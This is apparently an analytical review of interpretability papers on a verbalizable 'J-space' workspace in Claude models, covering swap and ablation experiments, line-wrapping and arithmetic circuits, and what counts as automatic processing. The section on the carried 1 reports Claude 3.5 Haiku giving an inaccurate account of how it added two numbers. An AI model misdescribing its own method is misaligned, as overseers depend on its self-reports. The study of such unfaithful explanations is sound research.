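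But the swap covered only the question. The question must have come after the passage, because attention in a transformer only reaches backwards, and a question placed before the passage would have held no trace of Spanish to swap. So the edit left every activation in the passage unchanged. To continue the text, the model could attend directly to the passage's tokens, some of which may carry "Spanish" in their own J-space components. Once it has written a few words of Spanish, those words also indicate which language comes next.

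The continuation may therefore depend on the workspace through positions that the swap didn't reach. The tasks still differ, because when the model named an author or a currency, it had the same access to the unedited passage but followed the edited question tokens. Continuation and report evidently get the language from different places, but the experiment can't show that the source for continuation lies outside the J-space. Swapping the two words at every position, including the passage and the reply, would be a better test.

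The inserted French sentence is harder to interpret. The researchers describe the swap as overwriting the surrounding language to match the intruding one. That is right if the question tokens carry only "Spanish". If they carry both "Spanish" and "French", exchanging the amounts leaves both in place, and the correct answer is "Yes" whether a passage switches from Spanish to French or from French to Spanish. The model may also have detected the change at the French sentence, and then needed only something like "mixed" or "switch", neither of which was part of the edit, to answer the question.

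### A property and its name

Other experiments in the same paper give better evidence that the model represents a property in two forms, one of which it can name. In one experiment, the researchers show the model some JavaScript and tell it to imagine that the code is Python. At the tokens of the code, they measure how strongly the activation matches the J-lens vector for "python". They also take a second measurement there with a probe, which is a direction in activation space. To compute it, they take the average difference between activations on real examples with and without the property, then remove the J-space component.

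They did the same for verb tense, part of speech and capitalisation, with 24 texts in each category. The instruction to imagine a property typically raised the J-lens measurement by several standard deviations but left the probe within about one standard deviation of its baseline. Text that actually had the property moved the probe by three to six standard deviations, sometimes without bringing its name into the readout. A sentence in the past tense moved the tense probe by six standard deviations while "past" stayed far down the list. The two forms can vary independently, so the word in the J-space isn't simply a by-product of the other representation. But probes only detect what is present and don't show which form the model uses.

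The task also affects whether the name appears. When the researchers asked the model to predict the next word of a passage with British spelling, it wrote "colour", but the name of the dialect appeared at few or no positions in the readout. When they asked it to identify the dialect of the same passage, the name appeared at several positions. They found the same pattern for tense, register, tone and grammatical number. In every case, the model's predictions matched the property under both tasks.

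### Forty-six characters

The line-length experiment tests for a case where the name appears only when a question requires it. The model reads a passage broken into lines of roughly equal length, as in an old email. It must then continue the text with correct line breaks, say how many characters a line contains, or give the first letter of that number's name. Models receive text as tokens, with no indication of how many characters each contains, so all three tasks require some form of counting.

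For one passage, the model continued the text and broke the line at about the right column, though the readout contained no number words or digits at any position in the prompt. The researchers then swapped each count in the forties for the corresponding count in the sixties at every position, and the line break stayed where it was.

When asked for the count, the model answered "46", and numbers appeared in the readout at twenty positions. After the same swap, it answered "65". When asked for the first letter of the count, it answered "F", and numbers appeared at even more positions, although the answer contained no number. The swap changed this answer to "S".

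Like the spider example, the first-letter question tests an unstated step. The measure is coarse, since counts in the fifties also begin with F and those in the seventies also begin with S. The direct answer is more precise but slightly off, because an exact mapping would have turned 46 into 66. In a related task with a 40-character line, the readout included "forty" and nearby numbers such as 39, 41 and 43, so the model may represent an approximate count spread over several numbers.

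The results were similar across eleven passages. The model performed all three tasks correctly on nearly every trial. Its answers to the two questions reliably followed the swap, but its line breaks did not.

### How Claude 3.5 Haiku wraps a line

Wrapping is one of the few automatic behaviours with a detailed account of its circuit. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen et al., 2025) traces the circuit in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a different model from the one in the swap experiments. In the paper's main example, lines have an implicit limit of 50 characters. The current line has reached 42 characters at the word "called", and the next word, "aluminum", takes up ten, counting the space before it and the full stop after it. Only eight remain, so the model should start a new line.

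The model first estimates how far along the line it is, in characters. Each input token's vector already encodes that token's length. Several attention heads in the first layer attend only to the last line break for the first few tokens of a line, then gradually spread their attention over the tokens after it. The amount of attention still on the line break therefore indicates roughly how many tokens have gone by. Each head in effect multiplies this token count by an average of about four characters per token, then adjusts for longer or shorter tokens. Heads specialise in different parts of the line, and their outputs add up. The combined output of five first-layer heads predicts the true character count with an R² of 0.93, where 1 would be perfect, and using eleven heads from the first two layers raises this to 0.97.

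Gurnee and colleagues averaged the activations for each character count from 1 to 150 and found that six dimensions captured 95% of the variation among the averages. Within those dimensions, the averages lie along a twisting curve rather than a straight line. Ten features in their learned dictionary mark overlapping stretches of the curve, with one active from about 35 to 55 characters and another from about 45 to 65. The researchers compare these features to place cells, neurons that fire when an animal is in a particular location.

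The curve lets the model compare the count with the line limit. The model represents the width of earlier lines on a similar curve, at the line-break tokens. An attention head uses inner products to determine where it attends. If the count and the width were represented along a straight line, their product would grow as either number grew, with no peak when the two were close.

A simplified version with a circle shows how curvature solves this. Put a count of i characters at an angle of 2i degrees, and a line width of k at 2k degrees. Suppose a head rotates every count forward by 16 degrees before comparing it with the width. The inner product of the two unit vectors is then

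cos(2° × (k − i − 8))

With a width of 50 and a count of 42, the two vectors line up and the result is 1, its maximum. With a count of 20, they are 44 degrees apart and the result is about 0.72. The same rotation aligns a count of 62 with a width of 70, so one head can detect that eight characters remain at any line width. The real curve bends through more dimensions, which makes nearby counts easier to tell apart.

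Claude 3.5 Haiku has several such "boundary heads", each with a different offset. A single head would give similar outputs for 5 and 17 remaining characters, but the heads' summed output distinguishes every value near the end of the line.

The last step is to check whether the next word fits. About 90% of the way through the network, the model represents the number of characters remaining and the length of the likely next word in nearly perpendicular sets of dimensions. It should break the line when the word is longer than the remaining space. Because of this arrangement, a flat boundary through the activations can separate words that fit from words that don't. On real text, a classifier using this boundary scored 0.91 at predicting line breaks, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

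Interventions support this account. Removing the six dimensions that hold the character count substantially worsened the model's predictions only where the next token was a line break. Gurnee and colleagues also replaced the pattern for 42 characters with the patterns for other counts, changing only those six dimensions, at the last two tokens and in three early layers. This was enough to change whether the model broke the line before "aluminum". The count therefore affects where the model breaks lines, and the model doesn't need to turn it into the word "forty" to use it.

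The decision to break the line may still involve the workspace. The two strongest inputs to the feature that predicts the break are a signal that the edge is near and a feature that promotes saying "aluminum". A planned next word is the kind of content that the J-lens detects. Replacing "aluminum" with "tin" should remove the break because the shorter word should fit, even though the number of characters already on the line would be the same. So "automatic" describes the counting better than it describes the choice of where to break the line.

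### A swap with little to exchange

The line-length swap is weak evidence because it edited numbers that the lens did not show. A swap only exchanges amounts that are already there, so the edit may have done almost nothing during wrapping. The fact that the line break did not move therefore adds little to the evidence from the empty readout.

Even a successful edit might have left the break in place, because wrapping depends on the difference between the line's current length and the width limit. The researchers made the swap at every position, including the earlier line breaks where the model represents the width, so it could have changed both numbers. If it turned a length of 46 characters into 66 and a limit of 49 into 69, three characters would still remain. In the aluminum experiment, the edit changed the count near the end of the current line but not the width.

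The swap could also have come too late in the network. Once the boundary heads have compared the count with the width, later layers need only the number of characters remaining. Near the end of a line this number is small, so swapping forties for sixties wouldn't change it. The paper reports that number tokens are absent from the readout during wrapping, which is evidence that the J-space doesn't hold this smaller number. But its systematic measurement covers only number words and two-digit integers, so it would have missed a digit such as "3".

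A more informative experiment would write "sixty" into the J-space during wrapping, at the strength it has when the model answers questions about length, and leave the width unchanged. If the break still did not move, the wrapping circuit would be unaffected by a false count that was definitely present. A second experiment could change the six-dimensional count while clamping the J-lens coordinates for numbers, as in the earlier reasoning experiment, to test whether the break moves without any change in the J-space.

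The empty readout is still good evidence, because the lens clearly detects counts in these passages when a question requires them. Together with the circuit in Claude 3.5 Haiku, it makes a non-verbal route for the count likely. The case would be stronger if both findings came from the same model. The lens's readouts are also noisy in early layers, so they can't rule out verbal content there.

The reported count and the count used for wrapping probably come from the same source. Gurnee and colleagues found that some of the counting heads also respond to the string "@@", which marks the start of a section in files that list changes to code. When they inserted "@@" into ordinary prose without changing the line length, those heads attended to it as well as to the previous line break, and the model's prediction of a new line became much less likely. Most of the 180 two-character strings they tried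 had only moderate effects. Inserting "@@" also distorted the model's judgement when they asked the model directly which of two lines was shorter.

Dehaene and Naccache, in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, cite evidence that visual illusions can affect what people see and report without necessarily affecting their hand movements. By contrast, the "@@" illusion affects both the model's action and its explicit judgement, which suggests that the two routes separate after the model has counted the characters. However, the comparison of lines did not test whether the judgement passed through the J-space.

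### What "automatic" means

The researchers call tasks that don't depend on the J-space "automatic" because many of them resemble things people do without deliberate attention. They also suggest that independence from the J-space could define automaticity in a language model. The claim that automatic tasks bypass the J-space would then be true by definition, since line wrapping would not have counted as automatic if it had followed the swap.

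The claim is informative about models only if there is another way of deciding which tasks are automatic. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* relies on tasks for which the distinction seems intuitively clear. Wrapping is a good choice because models get a lot of practice at it. Gurnee and colleagues cite an analysis of a 70-million-parameter model that found line breaks in fixed-width text among its top 400 clusters of skills. Detecting a French sentence is a less clear case. A reader might notice one without effort, but the model also has to understand and answer an explicit question about it, which looks a lot like report.

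Psychologists also divide automaticity into several properties. John Bargh's 1994 account distinguishes four features: a person may be unaware of a process, may not have intended it, may need little attention for it and may be unable to stop it. A process can have some of these features without the others. In the Stroop task, people name the colour of the ink in which a word is printed, and the word "red" in blue ink slows them down. They read the word without intending to and can't easily avoid it, yet they are fully aware of it. Independence from the J-space corresponds most closely to lack of awareness, in the functional sense of being unavailable for report. It doesn't establish whether a process is also effortless or hard to control.

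Dehaene and Naccache use "automatic" in much the same way as the Anthropic researchers, for processing without awareness, such as parsing a sentence or maintaining one's posture. They think the swap results closely match the division between conscious and unconscious processing in people, and they are especially struck that the character count becomes accessible when a task requires it. They helped develop the neuronal version of global workspace theory, so they are well placed to judge how well the results fit the theory. Their commentary is less useful as an independent check, because they wrote it over several rounds of discussion with Jack Lindsey of Anthropic, and the paper changed partly in response to their questions.

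The paper also compares line wrapping to blindsight, in which people with damage to the visual system can point to an object better than chance while reporting that they see nothing. Similarly, the character count affects what the model writes even when it is in a form the model can't report. The analogy is limited, because asking people with blindsight about the object doesn't make them see it, whereas asking the model "how many characters?" is enough to bring the count into its readout.

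The paper's discussion proposes a more useful criterion than "automatic", which is that a model uses the J-space when it has to pass an intermediate result to an arbitrary circuit that depends on the context. Wrapping always sends the character count to the same place, where it is compared with the line width. A question about the first letter sends the count to whatever circuit handles spelling, where it would not otherwise go. This criterion is close to Nanda's suggestion that information enters a shared format when many circuits might need it. In principle, one could count those circuits without using the J-lens. The researchers acknowledge that they can't yet predict whether a given task will use the J-space.

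Psychology also offers tests that classify a task without reference to the J-space. One is to add a second task, which should barely affect an automatic process. Dehaene and Naccache note that Claude gets moderately worse at arithmetic when it also has to hold a concept in mind. If wrapping is automatic, its accuracy should hardly change under the same conditions.

Another test, which Larry Jacoby developed in 1991 for human memory, sets an automatic response against an intention to avoid it. At Dehaene and Naccache's suggestion, the researchers adapted it for Claude. They gave the model sentences that imply something without naming it, such as one about croissants, the Louvre and a famous iron tower, and asked it to name either the implied country or a different one. They used 63 items on which the model normally succeeded at both tasks. Ablating the J-lens vector for the implied concept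 in the early workspace layers, from 38% to 54% of the model's depth, left naming almost unchanged but made the model fail to avoid the concept about five times as often. Ablating the vector for an unrelated concept from the same category had a much smaller effect.

This is better evidence for a link between the J-space and deliberate control, because the design of the task, not the outcome of the edit, determines which response requires control. It also complicates the idea that verbal report always depends on the workspace, since naming France is a report and it survived the early ablation. In later layers, from 75% to 92%, ablating the same vector made the model less likely to say "France" under either instruction, as one would expect so close to the output. Whether naming the country counts as automatic therefore depends on which layers the researchers edit.

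Dehaene and Naccache also proposed a test based on trace conditioning, in which an animal or person learns that one stimulus predicts another. This learning can happen without awareness if the two stimuli overlap in time, but it seems to require awareness if they are separated by a second or two. Lindsey's version for Claude uses sequences of words in which the first word determines the last. For example, a sequence that starts with "violin" always ends with "river", with a varying number of unrelated words in between. In preliminary results, ablating the J-space impaired the model's ability to complete the sequence when the gap was long, but not when the two words were adjacent.

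## What a model can still do with its workspace suppressed

The swaps in the language and line-length experiments targeted words the researchers had chosen in advance, and the language swap left the passage unedited. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* also reports a much broader edit, which removes whichever words are most active at every position in the text. Within the layers this edit covers, the model has no unedited positions from which to recover the missing content.

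### Removing the ten most active words

At each token position, across a band of layers, the researchers identify the ten most strongly active J-lens vectors and set the activation's projection onto each of them to zero. Because the vectors overlap, they have to be removed together. If they are the columns of a matrix V, and V† is its pseudoinverse as before, the result is

h′ = h − V V†h

In the earlier toy case, applying this to both word vectors turns (3, 0.8, 5) into (0, 0, 5). Removing v_s first and then v_t would leave (−0.384, 0.288, 5), because the second step adds back a negative component along v_s.

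The edit leaves in place the vector for any word among the ten most likely outputs of an unedited run. If the model is about to answer "Paris", the vector for "Paris" is probably among the ten most active, especially in later layers. Removing it would make the word hard to produce, however the model had arrived at it. Keeping the vectors for likely outputs focuses the test on what the model works out internally. The protection is imperfect, because removing "France" also weakens "Paris" if their vectors overlap.

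The ablation has three strengths: light, medium and heavy. Each removes ten vectors, but over a different range of layers. As a control, the researchers remove random directions over the medium range. They first tried the ablation on two-hop questions, such as the one about the animal that spins webs. The intact model answers nearly all of these correctly, but heavy ablation reduces its accuracy to near zero.

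### Fourteen tasks

The researchers then ran Sonnet 4.5 on fourteen tasks at each strength and compared it with the smaller Haiku 4.5, which they left intact. Two of the tasks are versions of the same mathematics test, and the table shows the other twelve.

| Task | What the model has to produce | Effect of ablation on Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU exam questions | One of the options given | Little or none |
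| Sentiment classification | A label | Little or none |
| CoLA, judging whether a sentence is acceptable English | A label | Little or none |
| Odd-one-out | An item from the list given | Little or none |
| SQuAD, answering from a passage | A phrase from the passage | Little or none |
| Two-hop questions | A word not in the prompt | Falls to near zero |
| TriviaQA, open trivia questions | A short answer not in the prompt | Falls well below intact Haiku 4.5 |
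| Analogies | The missing term | Falls well below intact Haiku 4.5 |
| Caesar cipher, in which every letter is shifted by a fixed amount | The decoded text | Falls well below intact Haiku 4.5 |
| Translation | A text in another language | Falls well below intact Haiku 4.5 |
| Summarisation | A summary | Falls well below intact Haiku 4.5 |
| Sonnet writing | A poem | Falls well below intact Haiku 4.5 |

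Dehaene and colleagues read these results as a selective impairment of flexible reasoning. That fits the results on two-hop questions and analogies, but the trivia result is harder to explain. The researchers list one-step factual recall among the tasks that don't need the J-space, and Anthropic's summary likewise includes "recalling simple facts". Yet performance on TriviaQA drops sharply. Some trivia questions describe their subject instead of naming it, so answering them may take two steps. But even one-step recall can depend on the J-space. In the earlier test that applied the same swap to many different questions, exchanging one country for another redirected the model's answers in 42 of 48 trials, and those questions named the country outright.

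The middle column of the table suggests a different dividing line. The five tasks that survive only require the model to choose a label or pick out something already in the prompt, whereas the seven that fail require it to produce words of its own. Nanda's account of factual recall would explain why this matters for trivia. If the model retrieves "basketball" and "Chicago" when it reads "Michael Jordan", the ablation can remove both before the model can select the one it needs. A multiple-choice question would supply "basketball" again in its options.

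The ablation spares the model's ten most likely outputs, which may also help some tasks survive it. If the model answers an exam question with a letter, the candidate letters are probably all among those ten, so the ablation leaves them alone when it answers. The same could be true of the items in an odd-one-out list. Some of these tasks' apparent independence from the workspace may therefore come from the design of the ablation.

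If the workspace serves only deliberate reasoning, it is surprising that translation fails when the workspace is suppressed. Two other experiments in the paper suggest why. When the researchers asked in Chinese for the opposite of "small", the English words "big" and "bigger" appeared in the readout before the model gave its Chinese answer. Replacing them with "long" and "longer" changed the answer to the Chinese word for "long". The researchers also found a feature in the model's multilayer perceptron blocks that responds to the concept of water in several languages, together with common French words, and promotes "eau". So the model seems to translate partly through a concept that is shared across languages and readable with the J-lens, and the ablation would remove that concept.

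### Writing the steps down

The remaining two tasks use GSM8K, a set of school-level mathematics word problems. The model writes out its reasoning before answering in one task and answers directly in the other. Ablation harms its performance substantially less when it writes out its reasoning.

According to the researchers, the written steps replace contents the model would otherwise have to keep in the J-space. Suppose a shop has three boxes of 12 pencils and sells 10. To answer directly, the model has to compute 36 internally and hold it long enough to subtract 10. If it writes "3 × 12 = 36", the 36 becomes part of the text, and the model can read it at later positions like any number in the question. Each step then needs only a short internal computation.

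Both versions use the same problems, so a difference in subject matter can't explain the result. But the ablation doesn't remove quite the same things in each. It spares the model's likely outputs, which include "36" when the model is about to write that number as a step. If the model answers directly, 36 is an intermediate result that it never writes, so the ablation can remove it. The model may therefore still use the J-space to compute each step when it writes the steps out, in a form that the ablation leaves intact.

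Restricting the ablation to the early workspace layers and dropping the exception for likely outputs would be one way to test the researchers' explanation. The exception should matter less there, since removing "France" from those layers barely affected the model's ability to name the country. If written reasoning still survived much better than direct answers, the explanation would have stronger support.

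### Ordinary text

At most positions in documents resembling the model's training data, the ablation disturbed next-word prediction much less than it disturbed the answers to two-hop questions. We would expect this if most prediction is automatic, but many words in ordinary text are also easy to guess from their neighbours, so a model could lose much of its understanding of a document and still predict "of" after "a large number".

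The predictions that did change tended to depend on something the model had inferred about the passage as a whole. In one case, the next word depended on the nationality of the botanist behind a species name. The intact model used that information, but after ablation it made a plausible, generic guess. Other examples involved the topic of a clinical paper and the historical setting of a speech. The removed vectors often corresponded to words related to the lost inference, which makes the examples more convincing than a drop in accuracy alone. However, the researchers selected these examples, so they don't show how often changed predictions can be explained this way.

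### Flatter descriptions of experience

In another experiment, researchers removed the ten most active J-lens vectors from the first third of the workspace layers in Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 as the models were asked to narrate their stream of consciousness. The models still wrote fluently about their own processing, but in a more detached, mechanical way. An experiential language score, which averages three yes-or-no judgements by Opus 4.6, fell sharply in all three models. Other perturbations of the same size, at the same layers and positions, left the score near its normal level.

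Before the ablation, words about mental life were common in the readout during these narrations. "Thinking" was among the top ten words at 58% of the combinations of position and layer, "thoughts" at 23% and "feeling" at 17%. These words appeared much less often among those the model was likely to write at the same positions. The ablation also reduced experiential language, though less sharply, when the researchers asked the model directly, "What's it like to be you, right now?"

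Ablating the J-space also flattened the model's descriptions of other people's experiences, such as that of someone who has just opened a letter from a person they haven't heard from in years. The descriptions kept their detail but read like logs of events. A model can't report a stranger's experience by inspecting its own activations, so the effect must at least partly concern how it writes about experience in general. The flattening therefore doesn't establish that the J-space gives the model access to an inner state that it then describes, and the experiment doesn't show whether the model's descriptions of itself are accurate.

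A simpler explanation is that removing the vector for "feeling" stops the model from using the word. Ablating "France" in the same layers left the model able to say "France", which is some evidence against this. But that ablation removed only one concept, and removing ten vectors at once could suppress vocabulary more strongly.

Opus 4.6 graded stories written under ablation as only slightly worse, but they too contained less experiential language, so a general loss of writing ability doesn't explain the change in tone. Silencing the broadcast heads, the attention heads that carry J-space content between positions, produced about a third of the drop that ablating the J-space did, while silencing random heads had almost no effect. This result also supports a role for the J-space, without removing any J-lens vectors from the activations.

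### Whether the failures show dependence

A task that fails under ablation may depend on the removed content, or it may just be more fragile than the others. A person with a fever may struggle with mental arithmetic and still recognise a friend, but this doesn't show that the fever has damaged a part of the brain devoted to arithmetic. Any large enough disturbance could produce the pattern in the table if the failing tasks were the most fragile.

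The comparison with Haiku 4.5 is some evidence against this. The ablated Sonnet 4.5 falls well below Haiku on translation and trivia but stays close to its own normal score on MMLU, whose exam questions are not easy. If the ablation simply made Sonnet a weaker model, we would expect its MMLU score to fall too. However, the tasks the ablated model still does well all let it choose from something given, which weakens the comparison.

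Longer answers may also be more fragile because small errors add up. If suppression spoiled 2% of words at random, a one-word answer would be unaffected 98% of the time, but a 60-word translation only about 30% of the time. Length could therefore explain some of the damage to summaries and sonnets, but not the damage to two-hop questions, which need only a one-word answer, or the results on GSM8K, where longer answers are less affected.

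The random-direction control is weaker than it could be. The researchers report it for the two-hop questions and ordinary text, but the comparison across fourteen tasks has only the intact Haiku as a reference. The random edit was also much milder than the workspace edit, unless the researchers enlarged it to match. In a residual stream with 5,000 dimensions, ten random directions contain on average 10/5,000, or 0.2%, of an activation's squared length, while ten directions chosen because they are strongly active usually contain much more.

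Edits of equal size, like those in the experiments on experiential language, would be a better control for the fourteen tasks. Even these might be too weak, since later layers amplify J-lens vectors much more than random directions. Researchers could instead strengthen a random edit until it changed as many next-word predictions on ordinary text as the J-space ablation does, then compare the two on two-hop questions. If the J-space ablation still did far more damage, fragility would be an unlikely explanation.

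Evidence from a different kind of damage would also help. Neuropsychologists are more confident that two abilities are separate when one injury impairs the first and spares the second, while another does the reverse. Removing the character count from Claude 3.5 Haiku mainly harmed its line breaks, which is close to the reverse case. But that was a different model, and the experiment didn't measure two-hop reasoning.

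For some tasks, swaps provide better evidence than any ablation could. General damage would be very unlikely to produce the specific changes that followed when the researchers swapped "spider" for "ant", one planned rhyme for another, or the English word behind a Chinese answer. We can therefore reasonably attribute at least part of the failures in two-hop reasoning, sonnets and translation to lost workspace contents. There is no such evidence in the paper for summarisation and cipher decoding, so their dependence on the workspace is less certain.

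### Whether the survivors are independent

Anthropic's summary overstates the experiment by describing it as "deleting the J-space entirely". About 25 J-lens vectors are active at a typical position in the workspace layers, and the ablation removes only ten. It also spares some words and doesn't cover every layer.

It is hard to say how much workspace content this leaves. The other fifteen vectors are weaker, and some overlap with those removed, so little may remain. But if the ten strongest all express one idea, such as "big", "bigger" and "large", the edit may remove that idea and leave several others. Comparing the three strengths doesn't help, because they vary the layers edited but always remove ten vectors.

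Even the ten removed words may not disappear completely, because the J-lens vectors are noisy. In *A Review of Anthropic’s Global Workspace Paper*, Nanda suggests that compensating by subtracting more than the measured amount may be justified, though this would also push the activation further along any error in the vector.

In the experiments on experience, removing more than ten vectors or extending the ablation to later layers tended to make responses incoherent. Haiku 4.5's text became incoherent before its descriptions of experience changed at all. So the claim that a model writes fluently without its workspace holds only for a limited ablation. Fluent writing might need some of the workspace contents that the limited ablation leaves in place, or the larger ablation might just do more general damage.

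Later layers can also rebuild what an ablation removes, which interpretability researchers call self-repair. The clamping experiment on two-hop questions is good evidence that Claude does something similar, with later layers using a concept's remainder to write the concept into the J-space. After an ablation, later layers could restore the original concept in the same way. Ablating more layers gives them less opportunity to do this, so a behaviour's survival under heavy ablation is stronger evidence that it doesn't depend on the workspace than its survival under light ablation.

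A model may also have two routes to the same answer, each sufficient on its own. Suppose it can classify a film review either by representing "negative" in its workspace or through a circuit that responds directly to words like "tedious". Suppressing the workspace route would leave the classification unchanged, even if the model normally used both. In mediation analysis terms, the direct route is sufficient, but the indirect effect through the workspace could still be large. A researcher could test for that effect by swapping "negative" for "positive" in the workspace of an otherwise intact model and checking whether the label changes.

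None of the fourteen tasks involves refusing a request, and their results don't clearly indicate whether refusal would survive the ablation. Recognising an openly harmful request resembles sentiment classification, which does survive. But some requests look harmful only once the model has inferred what the user is trying to do, and the ordinary-text examples suggest that the ablation removes this kind of inference.

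## Arithmetic: edits that fail and explanations that do not match

Mental arithmetic seems to use both the reportable workspace and automatic circuits within a single sum. Gurnee and colleagues found that a sum's intermediate results appear in the readout, and that changing them changes the answer. But the same edits mostly fail on the input numbers. An earlier Claude model also gave a false account of how it adds.

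### Twenty-one, forty-two, forty-nine

The researchers gave Opus 4.5 the prompt "calc: ( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =", which it correctly completes with 49. The natural intermediate results are 21 and 42, neither of which is in the prompt. At the final token, all three numbers are missing from the readout for roughly the first third of the network. They then rise in the ranking together until around layer 71, where 21 reaches first place. 42 reaches first place about eight layers later, and 49 does so only in the last few layers.

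To check this order without the lens, the researchers used activation patching, which inserts activity from other prompts. For the first step, whose result was 21, they averaged the residual stream over many prompts in which that result was some other value v, and subtracted the average over prompts in which it was 21. They then added the difference to the model's activation at a single layer. This changed the answer to the one that follows from v when they did it around layer 71, but had no effect at earlier or later layers. The same kind of edit worked for 42 around layer 79, and for 49 only near the final layer.

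In *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, Nanda finds this agreement between two methods compelling because it rules out many ways the readout could be spurious. He adds that the plot skips layers, so the steps may be less sharply separated than they look.

Patching shows when the model uses each number, but not whether it does so through the J-space or by another route. The difference vector contains everything that distinguishes a result of 21 from a result of v, whether or not it lies in the J-space. In the two-hop experiments, the J-space component was only a small part of similarly constructed vectors.

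Another experiment suggests that computed numbers do take up room in the workspace. The model copied an unrelated sentence while calculating 3² − 2 without writing it down. The answer reached the top five of the readout on 95% of trials, but on only 72% when the model also had to concentrate on a concept such as citrus fruits. At tokens where either the answer or the concept was in the top ten, the other was there too 9% of the time, compared with 29% in a control that took the two readings from separate prompts. Two concepts held together, such as citrus fruits and farm animals, shared tokens 46% of the time, close to the control's 53%. So a calculation seems to crowd out other contents in a way that a second concept does not.

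### Editing the steps of a sum

Swaps on Sonnet 4.5, with the same prompt, provide better evidence for a route through the J-space. Each swap covered every token position in the upper half of the network's layers.

| Swap | Answer it implies | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| 21 for 63 | 63 × 2 + 7 = 133 | Becomes the top answer |
| 42 for 63 | 63 + 7 = 70 | Becomes the top answer |
| "doubled" for "tripled" | 21 × 3 + 7 = 70 | Becomes the top answer |
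| The final 7 for another number | Depends on the number | Becomes likelier, but 49 stays first |
| 4 or 17 for another number | Depends on the number | Essentially none |

Inserting 63 leads to 133 at one step and 70 at the other. The edit therefore can't work just by pushing the model towards one answer, and later layers must be computing with the inserted number.

The word "doubled" isn't in the prompt either. When the researchers traced how J-lens vectors influence one another through the layers, "doubled" fed into 42, but "2" itself never appeared. The model seems to merge "multiply" and "2" into a single operation before applying it. It might do the same with "+ 7", although no single word like "doubled" describes that operation. This could explain why swapping the 7 only partly works.

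The researchers conclude from the failed swaps of 4 and 17 that the first addition happens outside the J-space. But the swaps began halfway through the network. In Opus 4.5, the number 21 was already rising in the readout in the early workspace layers, so Sonnet 4.5 may also have started combining 4 and 17 before the swaps began. Starting the swaps at the beginning of the workspace layers would show whether they came too late.

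The traced steps are also incomplete, because most of the influence on the final answer passed through parts of the activations that the J-lens vectors did not capture. The entry for 21 groups several near misses, including "twent", 26 and 29. The researchers suggest that the method picks up such neighbours while a concept is still forming, but the near misses would also be expected if the model first estimated the size of the sum.

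### How Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59

Another Claude model does make a rough estimate of this kind. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey et al., March 2025), researchers at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "calc: 36+59=". They described the model's activity in terms of learned features and estimated how strongly each feature influences the others. To find out what a feature does, they recorded its activity at the equals sign for all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99.

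The model adds along two parallel paths. On one, features for approximate values combine something near 36 with something near 60 and produce "the sum is near 92". The other path handles only last digits. One feature detects a number ending in 6, another detects a number ending in 9, and a "lookup" feature that responds to this pair activates "the sum ends in 5". The number ending in 5 that is closest to 92 is 95.

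The model never adds 3, 5 and a carried 1. This step is unnecessary because the rough path estimates the size of both whole numbers. Any estimate between 90 and 100 is enough to select 95, so the carry is implicit in the estimate.

Gurnee and colleagues later used the J-lens to examine addition features of this kind, including one that responds when a sum ends in 95. On the feature's input side, the lens shows one group of numbers ending in 5 and another whose last two digits are close to 95. On its output side, the feature promotes numbers ending in 95 and suppresses their competitors. It therefore combines the rough estimate with the last digit. The J-lens can express the feature's input and output, but only as bands of many numbers. Swapping two individual numbers would change little of that pattern.

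The lookup feature for numbers ending in 6 and 9 is also active in text where no sum is written out. In a list of academic citations, it helps the model predict that volume 36 of the journal *Polymer* appeared in 1995, which is 36 years after 1959, the year before the journal was founded. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced this feature with the one for two numbers ending in 9, the prediction changed to 1998.

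This qualifies the idea that information enters the workspace when many circuits might need it. The lookup feature is used in many contexts, but they need only its result. The procedure can stay inside the circuit even if the result enters the workspace, which would explain why 21 appears in the readout but the addition that produced it does not.

### The carried 1

Lindsey and colleagues also asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the sum in one word, and then asked how it had got the answer. It replied that it had added the ones to get 15, carried the 1, and added the tens. They traced the answer "95" again in this longer conversation and found the same features, so the different phrasing had not made the model switch to the school method.

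The researchers attribute the mismatch to how the model learned each skill. It learned to explain addition from people's written explanations, but it learned to add by whatever internal method improved its predictions. Training on those explanations does not specifically reward the model for describing its own method.

A model can accurately report what it is holding and still give a false account of its method. In the soccer experiment, the model named an item it was holding, while in the arithmetic case it had to describe the process that produced one. Nanda distinguishes between finding a model's variables and finding its algorithms, and says the J-lens mostly finds variables. A researcher watching the readout might therefore see 95 appear without learning that the model had combined a rough estimate with a last digit.

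Dehaene and colleagues compare the model with people, who can introspect mainly on slow, step-by-step thinking and often invent explanations for the rest. They suspect the J-space has a similar limit, but say this "isn't yet sufficiently documented". The 2025 experiment predates the J-lens and concerns one sum in one model. Researchers could look for "carry" in the readout both while a model adds and while it explains its answer. If the word appeared only during the explanation, the model would probably be reciting the school method. If it also appeared during the addition, a swap could test whether it affected the answer.

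### Other searches for a carry

*MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, looked for a separate "carry the one" variable in language models' addition. It took pairs of sums, one with a carry and one without, and transferred activity between them. This seemed to locate the carry at the last token, in the middle layers. But removing a carry also changes the tens digit. For example, replacing 17 + 16 with 17 + 12 removes the carry and changes the total from 33 to 29. The edit had probably transferred the tens digit rather than a separate carry, because it failed completely on random pairs in which the output didn't depend on the carry.

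*The Shape of Addition* (2026) treats the carry as something a model tracks, though perhaps as a matter of degree. It trains small probes on internal activations to decode each digit, the carry into it and a continuous "carry potential", a measure of how much value has accumulated from the context. The paper infers that the model lost a carry when it writes a digit that is one too low, and that it added a carry that wasn't there when the digit is one too high.

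Errors of this kind don't show whether a model carries or makes a rough estimate. If Claude 3.5 Haiku had estimated 36 + 59 as 89 instead of 92, the nearest number ending in 5 would have been 85, the same answer a forgotten carry gives. A continuous carry potential could also be part of a size estimate.

The details vary between models. *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization* (2026) cites Nikankin and colleagues' finding that language models do arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics" spread across many neurons, which fits the parallel paths in Claude. But in a small Llama model with extra arithmetic training, the last digit of each input was easy to decode while the last digit of the sum was nearly absent, so that model seems to have no clear counterpart to Claude's representation of "the sum ends in 5".

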